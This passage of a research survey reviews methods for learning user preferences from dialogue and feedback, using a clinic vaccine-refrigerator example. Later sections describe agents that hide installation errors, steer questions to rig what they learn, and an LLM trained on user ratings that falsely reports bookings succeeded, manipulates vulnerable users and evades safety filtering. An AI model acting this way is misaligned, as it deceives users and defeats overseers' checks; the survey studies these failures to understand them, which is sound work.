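$$\mathbb E\left[r\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\pi(a_t\mid x,\tau_{t-1})\right]$$

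where x is the task, a_t is what the model said at step t, and τ_{t−1} is the conversation before that. In other words, the model learns to imitate its own past conversations, and one with a score of 0.9 has three times the influence of one with 0.3. A variant called Swift first adjusts each score for how well the model usually does on that task.

The researchers tested this on three-step conversations in which the assistant could ask a simulated teacher for clarification. GPT-4o's overall rating of the conversation served as the reward. On two sets of science questions, the untrained model answered 10% and 6% correctly, Refit 28% and 24%, and Swift 24% and 26%. The best competing methods scored 20% and 14%, but the standard errors were about six points, so Refit and Swift's advantage is uncertain. GPT-4o rated the untrained model's conversations higher on average, even though training was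 meant to raise those ratings.

These questions had factual answers, so the model wasn't learning anyone's preferences. It stores what it learns in its weights and keeps no explicit estimate of what the user wants. Adapting the method to the clinic would require a score for whether each conversation led to a decision the nurse wanted. Obtaining that score is close to the original problem of finding the nurse's reward function.

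*UserRL* (2025) trains agents with simulated users in eight interactive environments. The trained agents did well with simulated users other than the ones they trained with, and with real users in some of the tests. These results are more encouraging than success with the same simulated user would be, but they don't establish that the agents learned real users' values.

### Goals that nobody listed in advance

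An interview usually begins before the user has worked out every detail. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) represents the user's preferences as a set of goals in plain language, which can grow, shrink or change during the conversation. The reward is the number of current goals that the agent satisfies. In the paper's main example, a shopper asks for cake ingredients, then decides on a vanilla cake for twelve, and later adds that it should contain no dairy. A fixed list of possible reward functions would need an entry for every such combination.

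The GOOD system has a language model propose goals, remove those that no longer fit, and compare sets of goals in pairs to judge which is more likely. A set that wins three comparisons and loses one scores 75%. The score is a readable measure of uncertainty, but it isn't the probability that the user has those goals. Two incompatible sets could both score 75% by beating the same weak alternatives.

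A small test with 30 multiple-choice questions measured ranking goals separately from generating them. When the right answer was among the 20 candidates, comparing them in pairs found it every time, while asking a language model directly did so 56% to 63% of the time. When the language model had to generate the candidates itself, ranking couldn't recover a goal missing from the list, and the pairwise method fell to 33%, slightly below the 37% for a model that just answered the question.

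In each of the three domains tested (shopping, household robotics and coding), at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat systems without explicit goals. The users were simulated, and language models scored the results. In a small check, people rated the shopping baskets and robot actions, and their ratings generally put the methods in the same order as the language models' scores.

Ma and colleagues deliberately treat the environment as fully observed. A shopping agent can remove "buy flour" from its list once flour is in the basket. The clinic's assistant can't check off "keep the hepatitis B vaccine potent" in the same way, because neither it nor the nurse sees whether the vaccine has stayed potent.

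An assistant can also infer an open-ended goal from a person's actions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It infers the design from what the person builds, so it can use a half-finished roof to work out where the next blocks go. This works because each action reveals part of the goal, whereas a nurse who sends every doubtful box to the laboratory reveals much less about c.

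### A conversation as the reward function

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) use a language model as a *verbal reward model*. It reads the transcript of a user's interview and a description of some new behaviour, then judges whether the behaviour fits the user's values. The system stores the user's words and examples as text and does not train a separate reward model for each person.

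Much of the method concerns how to produce a useful transcript. In the first experiment, the user had to decide what counts as "respectful" behaviour in a simulated orchard. The conversation went as follows:

1. The system sorted recordings of behaviour into groups and showed the user one typical example from each. The user said whether it was respectful and why.
2. A language model guessed which features the user was relying on and suggested others. The user explained which of them mattered, and could revise the earlier judgements.
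3. The system found a new example that its reward model was unsure about, and asked the user to judge and explain that one too.

To measure uncertainty in the third step, the system compares the probabilities that the language model gives to the labels "respectful" and "disrespectful":

$$U=1-|p_{\text{respectful}}-p_{\text{disrespectful}}|$$

U is 0.9 when the probabilities are 55% and 45%, but 0.1 when they are 95% and 5%, which makes the second example less useful to ask about. In the experiments, the system allowed one return to the earlier judgements and asked about one uncertain example.

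In the first experiment, 21 participants judged whether one agent in an orchard treated the others respectfully. The orchard was a six-by-six grid with apples, rubbish and four agents, each of which owned a quarter of the land. In the second experiment, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should endanger when every option could hurt someone. The dialogues took an average of 16 minutes in the first experiment and 18 in the second, and participants then labelled 50 scenarios. The researchers used some of these labels to test the reward models and others to train ordinary neural networks.

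| Method | Labelled examples per person | Respect | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal reward model with reflective dialogue | 4 or 6 | 68% | 65% |
| Verbal reward model without it | 4 or 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network for each person | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everyone | 30 | 48% | 77% |

The first column of results gives balanced accuracy, which weights respectful and disrespectful cases equally, so guessing would score 50%. The reflective dialogue improved accuracy by 9 points in this experiment and 12 in the second, although the second result was borderline, with only nine participants. The dialogue was clearly worthwhile compared with a handful of comments. But for the car, a simple network with 30 labels per person did much better, and it didn't matter much whose labels it used.

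Agreement between participants, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.336 for respect and 0.460 for the car, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Between them, participants used twelve different features to judge respect. One person considered only whether the agents stayed on their own land, while three people each used seven features. Only one pair of participants used exactly the same set. Some disagreement could reflect inconsistent answers from individuals, but the failure of the shared network suggests that people meant different things by "respectful".

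Participants said the system's suggestions sometimes changed their definition of respect. The researchers see this as part of constructing a preference, since a person may have no settled view of an unfamiliar case. These changes also mean the final labels measure what people thought after the dialogue, which may differ from what they would have said before it.

This experiment measured success against real people's judgements, but it involved no hidden state, because the researchers explained how each environment worked and participants could see the relevant facts. The language model was GPT-3.5, so a newer model might make better use of the same transcript. However, a newer model wouldn't change the form of the final reward, which is only 1 for acceptable behaviour and 0 for unacceptable, even though the system used finer probabilities to choose its question. A wasted vial and a useless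 injection might both score 0, which would leave the assistant with no estimate of c.

Blair and colleagues also tested the judgements without training an agent to maximise them. An agent searching for high-scoring behaviour could find cases where the reward model is wrong, and even the better model in the orchard was wrong about a third of the time. Using a large language model to score every training step would also be expensive.

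### Remarks that users make anyway

People who dislike an answer often rephrase the request, point out the mistake or say "not again". RESPECT, the system in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* by Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), learns from these reactions. Interaction-grounded learning methods try to learn what a reaction means from scratch, whereas RESPECT uses a language model's existing ability to recognise praise and frustration.

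Chen and colleagues tested it in a game with tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple shapes. The human player and the model saw the same ten figures in different orders. The player knew which three to five were targets and described them over several turns, while the model selected or deselected figures. The model could easily match a description such as "the bat" to the wrong figure.

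After each round of games, the researchers had the original language model read the records and classify the player's reaction to each move. They then trained the playing model on the moves that got positive reactions. They repeated this for six rounds. The share of games in which the model selected exactly the right figures rose from 31% to 82%, and the average game length fell from 8.9 turns to 6.7.

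To check whether players had become better at talking to the model, the researchers brought back the untrained version in the final round. It succeeded in 33% of games, almost the same as at the start, so most of the improvement came from training. Human pairs still succeeded every time.

The model could recognise approval before it was good at the game. When it classified a reaction as positive, human annotators rated the reaction as positive or neutral more than 90% of the time. Negative reactions were less useful, and training on them as well led to worse results. A negative reaction rules out only one of the 1,024 possible selections from ten figures.

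RESPECT stores what it learns in the model's weights. It keeps no readable record of the user's goals and does not estimate its uncertainty about them. The experiment used real people, but the researchers assigned their targets, so it tested whether the model learned to follow descriptions rather than whether it learned players' own values. The human and the model could both see all the figures, and only the human knew the target set, so there was no unobserved state of the world.

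### Training on ordinary conversations

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed WildChat, a collection of more than a million ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5% of messages, users tried an earlier request again with some feedback, and in only 1.25% they expressed praise or satisfaction. In most of the rest, they started a conversation or moved on to a new request. Silence after a good answer is therefore normal, and a nurse who says nothing about a quiet week may be happy with it.

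Jin and colleagues trained a model in two ways. The first rewrites an unsatisfactory answer using the user's next message and teaches the model to prefer the rewrite. In the second, a language model summarises a user's past messages as a *persona*, such as someone who likes concise answers with statistics, and a reward model uses the persona to choose between 64 possible answers. The system stores general improvements in its weights and individual preferences as text, which it can update without retraining.

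This division makes sense because users want different things. In a sample of 5,000 users, about 50% preferred detailed answers and 36% preferred concise ones. Both methods did better than the main alternatives on personalisation and following instructions, and human evaluators found a similar pattern. But a persona is a language model's summary of someone's messages, so an answer can match it and still miss a preference that the user never expressed or the summary left out. The persona also includes no explicit probability that it is wrong.

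Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, learn from the next message without writing a new answer or a persona. In their example, a user asks for "YES or NO" and the model replies with a whole sentence. The user objects. The method shows this objection to the same model and calculates how it changes the probability of each word in the original reply:

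$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Here x is the conversation before the reply, o is the user's objection, y_i is a word or part of a word in the reply, and y_{<i} is the part of the reply before y_i. If the objection reduces the probability of an unnecessary word from 50% to 5%, A_i is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to use that word in the same situation. If the objection makes a word more probable, A_i is positive and training makes the model more likely to use it.

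Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about users and the model, this method amounts to maximising the user's hidden reward function. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If the model treated the objection as ordinary evidence, the long reply should become *more* likely, because users are more likely to object after a long reply than after a short one. The method avoids this by telling the model to use the future message as guidance for its answer. The resulting change reflects the user's reward only if the model interprets that guidance correctly.

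The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of general answer quality and from 83.9% to 85.0% on following instructions. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on the first test but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding questions. The training conversations came from real users, but the tests were general, so the gains don't show that the models learned what those users wanted. The researchers tested personalisation separately, with simulated users whose preferences they knew. The method stores what it learns in the model's weights and has no explicit distribution over possible reward functions.

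### Noise and personal preferences

More feedback doesn't always make a model better. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied WildChat and another collection of conversations. When a language model checked every user message for feedback, it missed nearly two thirds of it, even with the paper's improved prompt. About 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. Some praise was also a bad training signal, because users were congratulating the model for ignoring its safety rules. A later section covers a more severe version of this problem, in which a model learns to manipulate users into approving.

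Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write better answers to requests that had led to complaints. It wrote one set of answers after seeing the complaints and another without seeing them, and the researchers trained two smaller models on each set. On a test with short questions, training on the first set gave better scores in three of four comparisons. On longer and harder questions, it gave worse scores in all four. This may be because the harder questions already specified what the user wanted, while the training taught the models to look for unstated wishes.

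In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that such results partly reflect how researchers evaluate the answers. They inserted errors into good answers, then had models revise the answers with and without feedback about the error. They repeated the comparison with complaints from real conversations. The last column of the table shows how often a language model comparing the two revisions preferred the fixed one, in cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem.

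| Revising model and source | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, introduced errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, introduced errors | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every row, but the judge's scores often didn't reflect the improvement, so it is hard to conclude from judges' scores alone that feedback is useless. The results for introduced errors are more reliable because the researchers knew what was wrong. For real conversations, another language model labeled whether a revision had addressed the complaint, and its labels agreed only weakly with a human annotator's.

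The researchers also had a language model decide which complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It kept 47.9% of them, and a human annotator agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its decisions. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, for example, the complaint is valid, but other users may want cheese. Excluding such complaints avoids teaching a general chatbot to apply one person's tastes to everyone, but they may contain most of what the clinic's assistant needs to know about the nurse.

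These methods store general corrections well but offer less protection against errors that users don't notice. One introduced error changed an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database into an instruction to delete every account. The simulated feedback pointed out the missing condition, but a real user who didn't notice the error might thank the model and run the command.

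## Feedback from users who see only part of what happened

When the nurse praises a flat temperature log, they are praising the week they believe took place. Unlike in the two-shelf problem, the assistant may know exactly what happened, but it can still infer the wrong reward function if it treats the praise as a response to the actual events.

### The return the user infers

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF learns from such feedback. In their model, the AI sees the full state of the world and the person sees only observations. From these, the person forms a belief B(s | o), which gives the probability of each possible course of events s after observations o. Let G(s) be the *return*, the total reward of a course of events. The person judges the average return under their belief:

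$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o(s))\,G(s')$$

where o(s) is what the person sees when s happens.

Suppose the refrigerator holds ten doses and c is 1, so a good week is worth 10 points and a week that ruins all ten doses is worth −10. In the bad week, the probe sits in the door and shows 5 °C while the vials freeze beside the vent. The nurse sees the same flat log in both weeks and believes there is a 90% chance that the week was good. The nurse therefore values each week at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points, which underestimates the good week by 2 points and overestimates the bad one by 18.

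Standard RLHF assumes that people compare actual returns. Lang and colleagues prove that if each course of events always produces the same observations, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, the return the person estimates from those observations, instead of the true return G, up to a constant. The trained AI then does whatever looks best to the person. The problem would disappear if the person were a perfect Bayesian reasoner who knew exactly how the AI behaves, because that person could calculate the AI's average performance without watching it.

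### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For a policy π, let J(π) be its true average return and J_obs(π) the average return it appears to have. Let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which the person overestimates the return, counting underestimates as zero, and let E⁻(π) be the average underestimate, defined the same way. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi)$$

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong relative to a reference policy, such as the truly best one:

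- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy looks better than the reference, and the person overestimates it more.
- *Overjustification*: the policy is worse than the reference, and the person underestimates it less. The AI gives up real value to make a better impression.

Overjustification can look like good communication. In one of the paper's examples, a doctoral student meets with an advisor for an hour each week. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to discuss next steps, but takes the whole hour to show how much work they did.

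Their main theorem is that if RLHF picks a policy that isn't optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look optimal to the person, then the chosen policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The chosen policy has a higher J_obs than the optimal policy but a lower J, so by the equation above it must have a larger E⁺ − E⁻. Compared with the optimal policy, either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification, or both.

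### An agent that hides its errors

The paper's main example is an agent that installs software on someone's computer. It first installs a graphics driver, and can then either stop or try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The person sees only a log. If the agent tries to install CUDA, it can either run the installation normally, which records success or failure, or add a command that suppresses error messages.

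Installing only the driver is worth 1 point, and installing both the driver and CUDA is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the agent hid the failure. A log with only the driver in it is ambiguous, because the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the person thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely when the log mentions only the driver. The person then values that log at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2 points. An agent that hides errors produces this log half the time and a successful log the other half, so it appears to earn 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 2 = 4.5 points but actually earns 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 5 = 3. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for a 10% chance of success and a 90% suspicion of hidden failure.

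| The agent's policy | True return | Apparent return | True return, 10% success | Apparent return, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation, even though logging them is better. If the person were more suspicious and thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely, they would also judge logging to be best.

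In the second case, the agent should stop after the driver, but stopping looks like a cover-up. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is called overjustification, and the agent loses 3.5 points by doing it. If the chance of success is above zero but below a third, the best policy won't look best to the user, however suspicious the user is.

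Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on a simulated person's choices. The agent switched between hiding and logging errors at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicts. There is evidence that real people make similar errors. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Some gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. The paper also cites research in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

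### Modelling what the user believed

If the AI knows what the person believed, it can credit the feedback to those beliefs. Lang and colleagues replace the actual returns in the usual comparison formula with believed ones:

$$P(o\text{ over }o')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\left(\sum_s B(s\mid o)G(s)-\sum_s B(s\mid o')G(s)\right)}}$$

The AI then looks for a return function G that explains the person's choices. In simulation, this led to the best policy in three of four settings where standard RLHF had failed. In the remaining setting, the first case in the table, the agent still hid errors even though it had the correct model of the person's beliefs.

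The reason is that different return functions can produce exactly the same feedback. In the clinic, suppose comparisons with an empty refrigerator, worth 0, show that the nurse values a flat log at 8 points. The assistant knows that the nurse gives the good week a probability of 90%, so it can infer only that

$$0.9\,G(\text{good week})+0.1\,G(\text{bad week})=8$$

The true values, 10 and −10, satisfy this equation, but so do 0 and 80. An assistant that settled on 0 and 80 would put the probe in the door on purpose. More comparisons of flat logs only confirm the same equation.

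Adding a function G′ to the return function leaves all the feedback unchanged if G′ averages to zero under every belief that the person's observations could produce. Lang and colleagues call the set of such functions the *ambiguity*, counting only those that some reward function on states could produce. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only an average of the rewards for the two cases. The ambiguity can be so large that the best policy under a return function that fits the feedback is worse than the one standard RLHF would choose.

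In another of their examples, an agent can produce a long log to prove that an installation worked. There is no ambiguity in this case, so modelling the person's beliefs is enough. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the belief model causes only a small error in the inferred returns. But the method needs the probability that the person assigns to every course of events after every observation. As the researchers acknowledge, people don't form such detailed beliefs. Nobody could write them all down, either.

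### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in terms of a limited number of *features*, such as whether a program is simple or has a security flaw. Let λ(s) list how strongly each feature is really present in a course of events, and let ε(o) list how strongly the person believes it to be present after seeing o. If R gives the person's reward for each feature, the true return and the person's rating are

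$$G(s)=\lambda(s)\cdot R\qquad\text{and}\qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o)=\varepsilon(o)\cdot R$$

To infer true returns from ratings, the AI must know which features matter, how to detect them in the actual events, and what the person believes about them after each observation. It doesn't need to know R. The ratings must also cover enough cases, which they do if the real features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of feature lists that the person has believed.

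In one example, a person rates programs but misses a security flaw in one of them. If the person never believes that any program has a flaw, the ratings contain no information about how bad flaws are. An AI could even conclude that the person likes flaws. The problem disappears if the person notices a flaw in another, otherwise identical program. If they rate the program with the missed flaw at 2 and the one with the noticed flaw at −8, the flaw must be worth −10. The AI can then correct the first program's rating to −8, even though the person still believes that program is safe.

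Similarly, if a nurse has once rated a box that visibly froze, the assistant has the missing number. If that rating is −10, the equation for the flat log gives 10 for the good week. This assumes that the nurse cares equally about frozen vaccine whether or not the log reveals it. If the nurse also minds being misled, that is a separate feature, and the assistant needs feedback from a case where the nurse discovered that a log was misleading.

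The AI doesn't need an exact list of the nurse's features. Lang and Forré prove that a richer model works if a linear map translates its features into the person's, both for what happened and for what the person believes, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the richer model. They suggest using the internal activity of a large language model as the features. One copy of the model would read only what the person saw, and the AI would fit a simple reward function to that copy's activity. It would then apply the same function to the activity of a copy that reads the full record.

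This is easiest when the person lacks information that nobody could recover from the observations. Researchers can then train the reward model on exactly what the person saw and give it the full record only afterwards. It is harder when the person has all the information but doesn't understand it, because the first copy has to misunderstand it in the same way. Lang and Forré suggest prompting that copy to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of the model, but they call this part speculative and haven't tested it. A prompt might change the model's output without changing its internal activity. The second copy also has to represent the truth in a usable form, which is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

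### When withholding information helps

Hiding information isn't always a sign of bad training. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI that shares a person's reward function but has to learn what it is. Each may see things the other doesn't. An action counts as *observation interference* if it gives the person less information than another available action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

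An agent that shares the person's goal will often reveal its errors. In one example, a software installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 point if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses half a point on average, so the person should skip it and earn 0. With a log, they can run it only after a success and earn 0.5 on average, so the agent turns logging on. This agent's reward depends on what the person can do with the information, whereas RLHF in the earlier example rewarded the agent for how its work looked.

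Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons why such an agent might still interfere.

**The agent knows something the person doesn't.** Suppose someone is choosing a version of CUDA from a list, and only the agent knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system. If the agent can't send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal on its own takes away information. But if the person knows the agent's rule, they can infer from the shorter list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the agent's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even if some of its individual actions do. The clinic's assistant could similarly help by hiding frozen vials from the list of available doses, if the nurse knows it does this.

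Suppose an agent needs to learn a person's preferences. The person is choosing between two similar computers, and the agent will later choose between two very different ones for them. The agent can learn which kind the person prefers by making the current options look as different as the later ones. This may benefit the person in the model, but it also misleads them about their current choice.

**The person makes mistakes.** A command has two options, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better option. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, people who read the manual choose correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, and average 3.86 points. People who read the summary expect a difference of 4, choose correctly 98% of the time and average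 3.93 points. The summary's small advantage depends on the assumption that people make more mistakes when they know that less is at stake.

Interference also destroys useful information. In a simulation with five products, the agent and the person knew about different product qualities, and the agent could hide the person's information about some of the products. If the agent knew nothing that the person didn't, interfering with each additional product lowered the average reward. The more the agent knew, the more products it was worth interfering with, up to a point.

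Conversation removes the first two reasons. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the agent can send messages freely, there is at least one optimal pair of policies in which it doesn't interfere to pass on what it knows. If the person can also send messages freely, the agent doesn't need to disguise choices to learn their preferences. These proofs assume that both sides understand the messages and that sending and reading them takes no time or effort. A nurse who gets forty alerts a day might still prefer a filtered list. The proofs also don't cover the third reason, which can arise even when both sides know the same things.

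### Mistaking means for ends

The nurse's feedback also depends on what they expect to happen next. They may be pleased to see a full refrigerator because it means the clinic can vaccinate children on Friday. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when an AI learns a reward function that mixes *terminal goals*, which people value for themselves, with *instrumental goals*, which they value for what they lead to. The *value* V of a state measures the reward that the person can expect from that state onwards. A learned reward function conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

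$$(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V$$

where r is the true reward and β is greater than 0 and at most 1. This β is unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann model.

Their example has three states, which could describe a clinic with irregular deliveries. While the clinic waits for a delivery, it earns 0 points a day, and each day there is a 1% chance that a delivery fills the refrigerator. The clinic loses 1 point a day while the refrigerator is full. The assistant can keep the stock there or release it for a vaccination day worth 20 points, after which the clinic waits for another delivery. Releasing the stock every time earns about 0.19 points a day on average. Never releasing it loses 1 point a day, the worst possible result.

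| | True reward | Value relative to waiting | 90% reward, 10% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a delivery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full refrigerator | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Vaccination day | 20 | 19.8 | 20 |

A full refrigerator has a high value because it is one step from a vaccination day. With 10% of that value mixed in, the assistant earns 0.96 points a day by keeping the stock for ever and about 0.21 by releasing it, so it never vaccinates anyone. In this example, any mixture with more than about 6% value has the same result.

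Marklund and colleagues show that standard reward learning can produce such a mixture. They assume that a person comparing two short stretches of behaviour counts the reward collected in each stretch plus the value of its final state, whereas standard methods assume that the person counts only the reward. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value function, up to a constant. Longer stretches produce a mixture of reward and value.

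The theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that learns a reward function that favors small signs of progress. A cured patient would stop coming, so the therapist might get more reward by repeating the early exercises.

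### What a stated reason adds

Suppose the assistant knows that the probe was in the door, but not whether the nurse relied on the log or read a laboratory report on the vials, and considers the two cases equally likely. If the nurse would give a thumbs-up 80% of the time in either case, a thumbs-up leaves the odds unchanged. But if 40% of nurses who relied on the log would write "Good, the thermometer never moved," and only 2% of those who had read the report would, that comment raises the probability that the nurse relied on the log from 50% to 95%.

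The remark is therefore evidence about the nurse's belief, which both belief models require. The assistant can treat the praise as approval of a week in which the refrigerator really stayed at 5 °C. A method that assumes the user values every feature in a stated reason would instead learn a reward for a steady thermometer reading.

The assistant can't tell from the remark whether the nurse cares about the reading or about the vaccine. It might be able to if the nurse gave a fuller reason, such as "Good, the thermometer never moved, so the vaccine is safe to use on Friday." The assistant could then infer that the flat log matters as evidence that the vials are safe, and the full refrigerator as a means to using them on Friday. Users often leave out such reasons because they seem obvious, so the assistant may have to ask.

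The assistant can also correct the nurse's belief before it learns from the praise. It could write, "The probe was in the door, and the vials by the vent may have frozen. Are you still happy with this week?" The nurse's second answer would then be based on a much more accurate picture of what happened. In Emmons and colleagues' model, this kind of message makes interference unnecessary.

These four papers don't test whether stated reasons help an AI detect false beliefs. Lang and colleagues used a simulated person who only made comparisons, Emmons and colleagues simulated choices between products, and the other two papers are theoretical. An experiment could show people records with known hidden failures, collect their ratings and reasons, and measure how much the reasons improve predictions of what they would say after seeing the full record.

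A reason can be useful even when the assistant doesn't know that anything went wrong. Suppose it has read the flat log and thinks the vaccine is 90% likely to be potent. The nurse then says the vaccine is fine. If this came from a separate check that is right 80% of the time, the probability would rise to 97%. But if the nurse adds "because the thermometer never moved", the judgment rests on evidence the assistant already has, and the probability should stay at 90%.

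## Users who change their minds and questions that influence them

The assistant helps the nurse judge the week better by telling them about the misplaced probe. But it also chooses what to mention, how to word each question and when to ask it, and these choices can influence the nurse's answers. If the assistant is scored by the reward function it is still learning, it may score higher by asking questions in a way that leads it to learn a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

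### Steering what one learns

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. Its example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker earns 10 points if banking is the goal, and becoming a doctor earns 1 point if medicine is. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine its goal by choosing whom to ask, and it gets more reward by asking the mother.

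The clinic's assistant could do the same with its wording. Suppose the nurse's c is 5, but the nurse says 0.1 when a question focuses on waste and 5 when it focuses on unprotected children. The assistant treats either answer as the true value of c. With a 31% chance that the box froze, it expects 6.6 points if it asks about waste and gives out the box, and 6.2 if it asks about children and tests a vial. It therefore asks about waste and gives out the box, which scores −8.5 by the nurse's real values.

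A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's behaviour can't change the reward function it expects to learn. Let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the process settles on the reward function R after that history. The average

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h)\,R$$

must then be the same for every policy π. The assistant's process fails this test because one wording leads to a c of 0.1 and the other to a c of 5.

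An agent with a riggable process may accept a guaranteed loss to get the goal it prefers. If asking the mother loses the child a point under either goal, the child will still ask her and collect 9 points instead of 1, although asking the father is better under both goals. Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid world. One agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but its reward was an equal mix of the two goals until it asked. It never asked and went straight for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9 points but which lost it 0.1 points under the doctor goal.

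An agent can sometimes manipulate even an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for the other colour winning instead. Whether or not it swaps, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for white winning and a 50% chance for black, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

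Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Bayesian learning about c meets this condition if c is a fixed fact about the nurse. If the assistant's speaker model predicts the answer "0.1" to a question about waste whatever the value of c, the assistant will learn nothing from that answer. More generally, the average of the assistant's possible posteriors equals its prior, so it can't expect to move its estimate in a chosen direction. A wrong speaker model can still mislead the assistant, but the assistant has no incentive to seek out the error.

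Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by tying the reward to what would have happened under a fixed policy. For example, an agent could maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own message, but it would learn nothing from that about the message it needs. The clinic's assistant could aim for the c that the nurse would have given a colleague before the assistant arrived, but it would then ignore anything the nurse learns later. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance.

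### Manipulation learned from approval

A language model trained on users' ratings can learn to influence those users even if it has no explicit estimate of what they want. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned either to say that the booking had succeeded, which is deceptive inflation, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement.

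The model also learned whom to manipulate. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it gave those users that encouragement and gave the rest sound advice. It identified the 2% from cues in their background, such as signs of dependence on the chatbot.

Neither safeguard that Williams and colleagues tried was reliable. First, they mixed in standard safety training data, which made up 75% of the data in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Second, they used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped making false claims about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Scores on common tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the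 scores were the same as before training.

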